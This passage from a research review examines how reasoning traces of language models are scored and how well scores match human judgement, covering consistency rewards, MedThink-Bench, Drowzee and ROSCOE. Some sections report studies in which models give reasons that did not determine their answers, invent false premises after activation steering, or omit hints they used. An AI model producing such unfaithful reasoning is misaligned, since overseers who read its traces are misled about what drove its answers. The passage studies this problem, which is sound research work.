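Shu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Consistency fell late in training when they rewarded only the answer, but stayed almost perfect when they also rewarded the reasoning. All three studies used fairly small models that work with images, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in the largest current models.

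### Rewarding consistency

Cao and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency by giving inconsistent responses less reward. They trained a small classifier, ModernBERT, on GPT-5's labels. Given the question, the trace and the statement "The final answer is" followed by the model's answer, the classifier estimates the probability that the trace supports the statement. It agreed with GPT-5's labels on 87% of the responses held back for testing, but on only 81% of the mathematics responses.

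The estimated probability becomes an extra reward. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training favours those that score above the group's average. CORA calculates this advantage separately for the two rewards:

advantage = α × (task reward − mean) / standard deviation + β × (consistency reward − mean) / standard deviation

Each mean and standard deviation is for one type of reward within the group. The task reward covers the answer and its format, and α and β set the weight of each part.

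Keeping the rewards separate matters when all the responses in a group are correct. If the program added the rewards together first, the totals would differ only in consistency, and dividing by their standard deviation would magnify even small differences. With separate terms, a low β limits the effect of those differences. When Cao and colleagues added the rewards together instead, inconsistency fell further on three of the five benchmarks, but accuracy was lower on all five.

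The next table shows the results for the best of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answer-only (%) | Accuracy, CORA (%) | Inconsistency, answer-only (%) | Inconsistency, CORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench, spatial questions | 77.75 | 78.24 | 8.08 | 7.36 |
| MathVision | 12.99 | 17.00 | 15.80 | 8.28 |
| MathVista | 67.90 | 69.30 | 9.89 | 6.48 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.10 | 76.60 | 16.29 | 3.37 |
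| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.28 | 31.83 | 12.54 | 2.50 |

Inconsistency fell on every benchmark, and fell sharply on the puzzles, but most of the accuracy gains were small. The smaller models had mixed results. On MathVision, the 2-billion-parameter model became less accurate, and its inconsistency rate rose from 47% to 55%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write too little meaningful reasoning for the reward to help.

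A separate breakdown of the same model's MathVision responses gives inconsistency rates of about 61% before CORA and 31% after it, instead of 15.8% and 8.3%. The two calculations may differ in how they count responses without a clear answer. The rate fell by about half in both, but the large gap between them leaves it uncertain how common the problem is.

On PuzzleVQA, the share of all responses with a correct answer but inconsistent reasoning fell from 12.9% before CORA to 2.9% after it. The share that were both correct and consistent rose from 62.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so CORA mainly improved the match between traces and answers that were already correct.

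A consistency reward can also encourage wrong answers with matching reasons. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini on the spatial questions, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%. The share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

The pupils' mistakes are an example of reasoning that was consistent with the answer but did not determine it. The prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 the wrong answer before it wrote any reasoning. The trained Llama model could recover that answer from the reasoning in 42.9% of cases, so in those cases the two were consistent by this test.

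A model can also settle on an answer internally before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in five small models from 2024, using two-option questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

Cox and colleagues recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text, just before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. For a new question, they predicted the answer from how closely the activations pointed in that direction.

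The predictions were accurate on three of the four tasks, with an AUC above 0.9 for nearly every model. They were less accurate on logic problems, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also generally helped the models most on these problems, so the models may have worked out more of the answer while writing.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affected the answer by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than changes of the same size in random directions. In one example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model originally gave a true premise and the right answer. After the change, it gave the wrong answer and supported it with the false premise that Messi is a basketball player.

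Cox and colleagues sorted the reasoning behind the reversed answers into four types, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| | Answer follows from the premises | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

Everything in the middle column passes a consistency test, including the Messi example, where the model invented a reason for an answer that the experimenters had pushed it towards. Checking the trace against reference facts would catch that example, but it would miss answers that don't follow from the reasoning, as in the Canadian case.

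These results come from small models and an artificial change to their activations. In a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues also tested, the change rarely reversed the answer. The trace can also still influence an answer that was predicted early. When the experimenters replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer usually stayed the same, but on one task, misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time for all five models.

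Larger reasoning models can also leave out what influenced them. Santano cites *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions. When the models used a hint, the share of traces that mentioned it was often below 20%. A trace that omits the hint can still give a complete argument for the hinted answer, so it would pass a consistency test.

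## How closely do the scores agree with human judgement?

A reasoning score is useful only if it separates traces that competent people would accept from those they would reject. To test this, researchers have people grade a set of traces, run the scoring method on the same traces, and compare the results. The measured agreement depends on which statistic is used, how much the graders agree with one another, and what they were asked to judge.

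### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of labelled traces on which the method and the human give the same verdict. PRIME, for example, uses it to compare checkers with expert labels. Accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If experts accept 90 of 100 traces, a method that accepts everything is 90% accurate but finds no errors.

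Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if both raters kept their own proportions of "accept" and "reject" but assigned their verdicts at random. For the method that accepts everything, both terms are 0.9, so kappa is 0. If a method accepts 90 traces, as the experts do, and matches their verdicts on 94, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67.

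When the grades are numbers, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points come to a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change *r*, so a judge that gives every trace 0.3 more than the expert still has an *r* of 1. Spearman's correlation uses the same calculation on the scores' ranks.

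Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Somers' D is related to Kendall's tau and suits yes/no labels, such as whether a trace contains an error. Across all pairs of one sound trace and one flawed trace, it is the share in which the sound trace scores higher minus the share in which the flawed trace does. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a D of 0.5 means that the sound trace scores higher in about 75% of pairs.

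### When the human judges disagree

If two people disagree about a trace, no method can match both. Yeadon and colleagues' two sets of physics annotations agreed on 79.3% of traces. A method could at best match both sets on those traces and one set on the rest, which would give an average agreement of about 90% with the two sets.

Disagreement between experts also limits how closely a method's scores can correlate with theirs. Suppose each expert's score is a shared judgement plus an independent error, and the scores of two equally reliable experts correlate at ρ. A method that matched the shared judgement perfectly would correlate at only √ρ with either expert.

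In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents plan experiments, two experts' scores for predictive reasoning on single traces had a Spearman correlation of 0.651, which puts the limit at roughly 0.81. The automatic judge, which averaged the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had correlations of 0.590 with one expert and 0.723 with the other, so it agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other.

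When the scores were averaged for each model, the judge's correlations with the two experts rose to 0.862 and 0.920. Averaging over many traces cancels much of the error in single grades, so a method can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one trace.

Human agreement can be much higher when the task is narrow. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two people rated generated problems from 1 to 5 on four qualities and agreed with a kappa of 0.903. A language-model judge had a kappa of 0.887 with one of them and 0.880 with the other. However, the two people rated only 20 problems, and they did not rate any reasoning.

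A score that agrees well with human judgement on one criterion may agree less well on another. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that an evaluator tuned for one criterion will not necessarily work for another, because the criteria have different aims.

### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) directly compares several scoring methods. It introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 hard medical questions from ten public datasets. The questions cover ten areas, including pathology, diagnosis, treatment and pharmacology. Two physicians independently listed the reasoning steps each question requires, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the questions with written reasoning, which medical professionals graded.

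In one question, a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows new signs of pneumonia. The model must choose the most likely microorganism. The physicians' reasoning has three steps:

1. The fever and the blood results suggest a bacterial infection.
2. Pneumonia that starts a week after admission is probably hospital-acquired.
3. In patients who are not on a ventilator, the most common cause of early hospital-acquired pneumonia is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

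Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps but then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Its reasoning scores 2/3, even though its answer is wrong.

The experts' grade is the number of necessary steps that appear in the trace, divided by the number of steps that are necessary. Zhou and colleagues compared this grade with three kinds of automatic score:

- **Text similarity** compares the trace with the physicians' reasoning. The five metrics were BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT, a neural model trained on human ratings of text.
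- **A judge without a reference** estimates how many steps the question requires and how many of them the trace supports.
- **A reference-based judge** receives the question, the whole trace and one of the physicians' steps at a time, and decides whether the trace supports that step. The score is the share of steps that get a yes.

The next table shows how well each method agreed with the experts. The Pearson correlations measure agreement on scores for individual traces, and their ranges are across the twelve models. Kendall's tau measures agreement on the ranking of the models.

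| Method | Pearson's *r* | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, five metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without a reference | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Reference-based judge | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the reference-based judge put 62 pairs in the same order as the experts and reversed four. The judge without a reference matched the experts on 35 pairs and reversed 31, which is little better than chance. The worst text-similarity metric reversed 46.

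Med42-70B had the highest average BERTScore, but the experts ranked it last. The lowest average was for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, which the reference-based judge placed among the three best models.

The judge without a reference also scored far too high. Its averages ran from 0.823 to 0.907, while the experts' ran from 0.453 to 0.759. The reference-based judge's averages ran from 0.482 to 0.769, close to the experts', and it ranked the same models best and worst as they did.

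For single traces, the judge's scores agree well but not completely with the experts' grades. A straight-line fit to the judge's scores accounts for 76% of the variation in the experts' grades (*r*²) for the model with the highest correlation and 46% for the model with the lowest.

### The reference matters as much as the judge

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, was the same judge with and without the physicians' steps as a reference. Its correlation with the experts was at most 0.27 without the steps and at least 0.68 with them. The quality of the judge therefore cannot explain the difference.

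Without a reference, the score depends on the judge's medical knowledge and its estimate of how many steps the question requires. An error in either can make the score wrong. If the judge's estimate in the pneumonia case were two steps, Llama's reasoning would score 100%.

Zhou and colleagues then kept the same reference and had ten different models judge the same traces from Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, but three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages of 0.704 to 0.891. The score is the share of steps that get a yes, so the small judges must have accepted many steps that the larger ones rejected. Rewording the prompt five ways made little difference, with averages from 0.538 to 0.567.

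GPT-4o-mini failed as a judge when it had no reference steps, and the small Llama models failed even when given them. An evaluator with a fairly capable judge model would probably gain more from adding expert reference steps than from switching to another model of similar ability.

This may be less true of current models, which contain much more knowledge than GPT-4o-mini. On the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues studied, Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844 without a reference. The larger judges had similar averages, but they may still have disagreed about individual traces.

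The size of the advantage is also uncertain because Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' grading in two ways. In one description, the experts decided for themselves which steps each question required. In the other, they checked whether each annotated step appeared in the trace. If they did the latter, the experts and the reference-based judge used the same checklist, while the other judge had to generate its own. Some of the high correlation would then come from the study's design.

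The two versions of the paper also differ on what the judge without a reference received. Zhou and colleagues list only the question and the trace in the preprint, but add the answer in the published version. If they mean the correct answer, knowing the answer was not enough to judge the reasoning.

### Agreement about which steps are present

The experts' grade measures how many of the necessary steps a trace contains. False statements do not directly lower this grade or the recall of triples.

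This may help explain why MedGemma-27B had the highest expert grade for reasoning, 0.759, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower grade for reasoning. A model can mention most of the relevant considerations and still miss the one that decides the answer, as Llama did in the pneumonia case. The strong correlations are therefore good evidence that the judge can recognise necessary steps, but weaker evidence that it can detect false ones.

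Zhou and colleagues also calculated the judge's precision and recall, treating the experts' assessments as correct. Precision averaged 0.849, so experts rejected about 15% of what the judge accepted. Recall averaged 0.839, so the judge missed about 16% of what the experts accepted. In one false acceptance, the judge gave credit for an idea that the model had tried and later abandoned. In one false rejection, it marked key information as missing, although the experts found the essential points in the trace.

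### Time and cost

The next table shows the average time each method took to assess reasoning on MedThink-Bench.

| Method | Minutes | Fees for model access |
|---|---|---|
| All text-similarity metrics together | 9.0 | None |
| Reference-based judge, GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | $0.80 |
| Reference-based judge, MedGemma-27B | 74.8 | None |
| Reference-based judge, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 310.7 | None |
| Experts | 3,708.3 | Not applicable |

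The experts needed about 62 hours, and GPT-4o-mini took 1.4% of that time. The two judges with no fees ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the table does not include the cost of running it.

The table also leaves out the work of writing the reference steps, which took at least two physicians per question. Evaluators do this work once and can then grade any number of models, so the method is most useful for a fixed set of questions that many models will answer. It is much less useful for checking a single answer to a new question.

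### Drowzee's 99.6%

Two small tests compare Drowzee's verdicts with human ones.

Li and colleagues first tested Drowzee on the same 270 responses they had used to choose the threshold of 0.8, 30 from each of nine subject areas. They report that it classified all of them correctly, and estimate a success rate of 99.6%.

This figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the trials. If *s* of *n* trials have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For 270 successes in 270 trials, that is 271/272, or 99.6%.

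The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones and that nobody adjusted the method to fit those earlier cases. Here the threshold was set and tested on the same cases, so the estimate is probably too high.

Li and colleagues also explain the result only for flagged responses, saying that every response with a similarity below 0.8 was a hallucination. This describes precision but does not show how many errors scored above 0.8. Suppose that Drowzee flagged 270 hallucinations correctly and missed another 100. Laplace's rule would still give 99.6%, but Drowzee would have found only 73% of the hallucinations.

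The number of trials is doubtful too. If the figure concerns flagged responses, *n* should count only those, and a typical sample would also contain responses that passed. At the paper's hallucination rates, between 67 and 161 of the 270 responses would be flagged, and the rule would then give 98.6% to 99.4%. The difference is small, but large enough that the decimal place in 99.6% means little.

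### Can 100 cases separate 100% from 97%?

For the second test, Li and colleagues compared Drowzee with four other methods on 100 cases that people had already verified. The last column of the table gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each success rate. It has no interval for KoLA, a benchmark of world knowledge, because KoLA's result is a standardised F1 score and may not be a simple count of successes.

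| Method | How it checks a response | Result (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowzee | Similarity of semantic structures | 100 | 96.4 to 100 |
| FActScore | Atomic facts checked against sources | 97 | 91.5 to 99.4 |
| TruthfulQA | A language model trained to recognise true answers | 89 | 81.2 to 94.4 |
| HaluEval | String matching | 85 | 76.5 to 91.4 |
| KoLA | Standardised F1 score | 82 | Not calculated |

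The interval for Drowzee is easy to work out. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 100 successes in a row is *p*¹⁰⁰. The lower limit is the value of *p* for which this probability is 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/100) = 0.964

A method that fails on one case in 30 could therefore plausibly have produced a perfect result. FActScore's interval overlaps with Drowzee's, but the two methods judged the same cases, so a paired comparison is more informative. They differed on only three cases, and Drowzee was right each time. If the methods were equally good, all three differences would favour the same method with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the test cannot distinguish a score of 100 from one of 97.

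Drowzee was more accurate than string matching. It was right on all 15 cases that string matching got wrong, and chance would produce such a one-sided result less than once in 10,000 tests.

That comparison holds only for these cases. Li and colleagues describe the cases as manually verified but do not explain how they selected them. If they overlap with the 270 used to set the threshold, a perfect score is less impressive. The perfect score is also surprising given the weaknesses of the published formulas.

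The evidence is weaker still for Drowzee's division of hallucinations into knowledge errors and inference errors. In a manual check of only 100 cases, GPT-4 was about 71% accurate at this task, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 80%. If GPT-4 and the human reviewers each labelled half the cases as inference errors, 40% as knowledge errors and 10% as both, they would agree on 42% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.5.

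Three of the paper's authors also sorted 100 hallucinations independently, then discussed them until they agreed on one set of labels. Only their agreement before the discussion could show how clear the categories are to people.

### ROSCOE

Researchers were comparing scores for reasoning with human labels before language-model judges became common. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores in four groups. Most of them need no reference reasoning, because they compare the trace with the question or with itself:

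- **Semantic alignment** matches each step with the most similar sentence in the question, using embeddings. Steps that resemble nothing in the question lower the score.
- **Semantic similarity** compares larger pieces of text, such as the whole trace and the whole question, and looks for steps that repeat earlier ones.
- **Logical inference** uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that two statements contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the highest probability it finds, so one clear contradiction is enough to lower it.
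- **Language coherence** covers grammar and how predictable the text is to GPT-2.

Five expert annotators looked for errors in reasoning that GPT-3 and similar models had written for five datasets. The table gives Somers' D for two older metrics and for ROSCOE's first two groups, using the embedding model that Golovneva and colleagues trained for the purpose. Since ROSCOE's results are mostly positive, a positive value presumably means that flawed traces tend to score lower.

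| Dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | ROSCOE, alignment | ROSCOE, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about passages | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.578 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 0.252 | 0.235 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.557 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.530 |
| CosmosQA, common sense | −0.441 | −0.420 | 0.555 | 0.593 |
| SemEval, common sense | −0.478 | −0.295 | 0.337 | 0.411 |

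ROSCOE does better on four datasets, and on the two common-sense ones the older metrics tend to give flawed traces higher scores. On e-SNLI, both ROUGE-L and BERTScore do better than these versions of ROSCOE. Golovneva and colleagues report that ROSCOE does best on every dataset, but on e-SNLI it does so only with a different, general-purpose embedding model, reaching 0.799.

The older metrics were also at a disadvantage. ROUGE-L and BERTScore normally compare a text with a reference, but here they compared the trace with the question, so a trace that copies the question scores well even if its reasoning is poor. The results are therefore weak evidence of how ROUGE-L would perform with an expert explanation as the reference.

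### The maximum over error types

Each number in the ROSCOE table is the highest significant correlation for any one of the annotators' nine error types, which include arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, repetition and bad grammar. A metric that detected repetition perfectly but missed every arithmetic mistake would therefore score 1.

In a separate test, Golovneva and colleagues damaged correct reasoning, for example by duplicating a step or changing a number, and checked whether the scores fell. On EQASC, a dataset of common-sense explanations, both the alignment and similarity groups had a D of 1.000. The scores that measure repetition had detected every duplicated step, which is one of the easiest errors to find automatically.

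Taking the maximum also favours methods with more scores to choose from. Suppose a metric has no real relation to any of the nine error types and the nine tests are independent. The probability that at least one correlation is significant at the 5% level is then 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The alignment group has four scores that need no reference. If its result is the best of all 36 combinations, the probability rises to 84%. Chance selection is unlikely to explain a D of 0.824, but it could inflate some of the smaller values.

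Correlations were generally higher for artificial errors than for human labels. On the maths dataset AQUA, with artificial errors, the alignment and similarity groups had correlations of 0.971 and 0.982, while on GSM8K, with human labels, they had 0.392 and 0.514. The datasets differ, but a sentence that a program has damaged is probably easier to detect than a mistake a model makes naturally. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) also uses Somers' D to evaluate a newer metric on both damaged and expert-graded traces.

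ROSCOE also illustrates a problem with fixed thresholds such as Drowzee's 0.8. Within one dataset, the scores of damaged and undamaged reasoning were well separated. But a threshold of about 0.95, which worked for finding repetition in EntailmentBank, would have marked nearly all the reasoning in EQASC as faulty, even when it was undamaged. A high Somers' D shows that a score ranks traces well, but a tester who needs a verdict still has to choose a threshold for each kind of question.

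### Agreement on causal graphs

The clearest figures for agreement between people and a graph-based score come from CausalPhys, which compares explanations of physical events with expert causal graphs. Tang and colleagues selected 320 examples, 20 from each of the 16 categories. A trained human annotator and GPT-5.4 judged whether each explanation contained the parts of the reference graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same examples with the same prompts. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa.

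| Comparison | Entities | Relations | Descriptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and the human annotator | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Kappa is particularly useful for relations because most explanations in the benchmark leave out most of the causal links. If each rater found a quarter of the links, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they agreed on about 94% of the links.

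Tang and colleagues also reworded each question in three ways and counted a verdict as stable only if it was the same for all the versions. The overall result was 0.90. Their table also labels this figure as kappa, but the description fits a simple percentage, so it shouldn't be compared with the other two rows.

These are strong results for the narrow task of finding a given cause or link in an explanation. But there was only one human annotator, so we don't know how closely two people would agree. The test also used GPT-5.4 as the judge, while the benchmark's main results came from GPT-4o, an older and weaker model that may agree with people less well.

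Agreement about the parts of a graph also doesn't establish agreement about the quality of an explanation. The annotator and the judge could both correctly report a missing link in a sound explanation that uses different steps. To test the whole method, people would need to grade the explanations without seeing the graph.

### Graph scores and judges on the same traces

The studies above use different traces, people and questions, so their figures cannot show whether a graph-based score or a reference-based judge agrees more closely with human opinion. A kappa of 0.82 on causal links and a Pearson correlation of 0.87 on medical steps are also not on the same scale. A fair test would apply both methods to the same traces and compare the results with the same human labels. A brief search found no study from 2026 that does this.

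Kim and Yang compared *TRACE*, their score for the roles of sentences in an argument, with a language-model judge. The two agreed on 64% of cases in the mathematics category of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge chooses between two responses. If both choices were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.28. The comparison used no human labels, so it cannot show which was right when they disagreed.

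In the nearest match, *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question in two languages and compared the resulting reasoning traces using three scores. The first, a structural score, matches each step with the most similar step in the other trace, much as BERTScore matches tokens. The second measures whether the matched steps come in the same order. The third compares a single embedding of each response.

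Bilingual annotators, who did not see the scores, rated whether pairs of traces from Claude Opus 4.6 contained equivalent reasoning. They rated 60 English-Chinese pairs and 60 English-Spanish pairs, and every trace reached a correct answer. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and the human ratings.

| Score | English and Chinese | English and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Matching steps | 0.37 | 0.44 |
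| Order of steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole responses | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Both scores based on steps correlated moderately with the human ratings, while the comparison of whole responses had no detectable correlation with them. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which probably lowered all the correlations. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 for the Chinese pairs and 0.58 for the Spanish ones.

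Sun and colleagues also gave a language-model judge the two traces and the same instructions as the annotators. The judge agreed with the human consensus less closely than the structural score, a simple comparison of steps, did. It never used the label "substantially different".

The result doesn't contradict MedThink-Bench, where the successful judge was given expert steps. Here the judge had no expert reference, and the structural score compared sentences rather than triples. The annotators also judged whether two traces contained the same reasoning, and two traces can match closely even when both make the same mistake.
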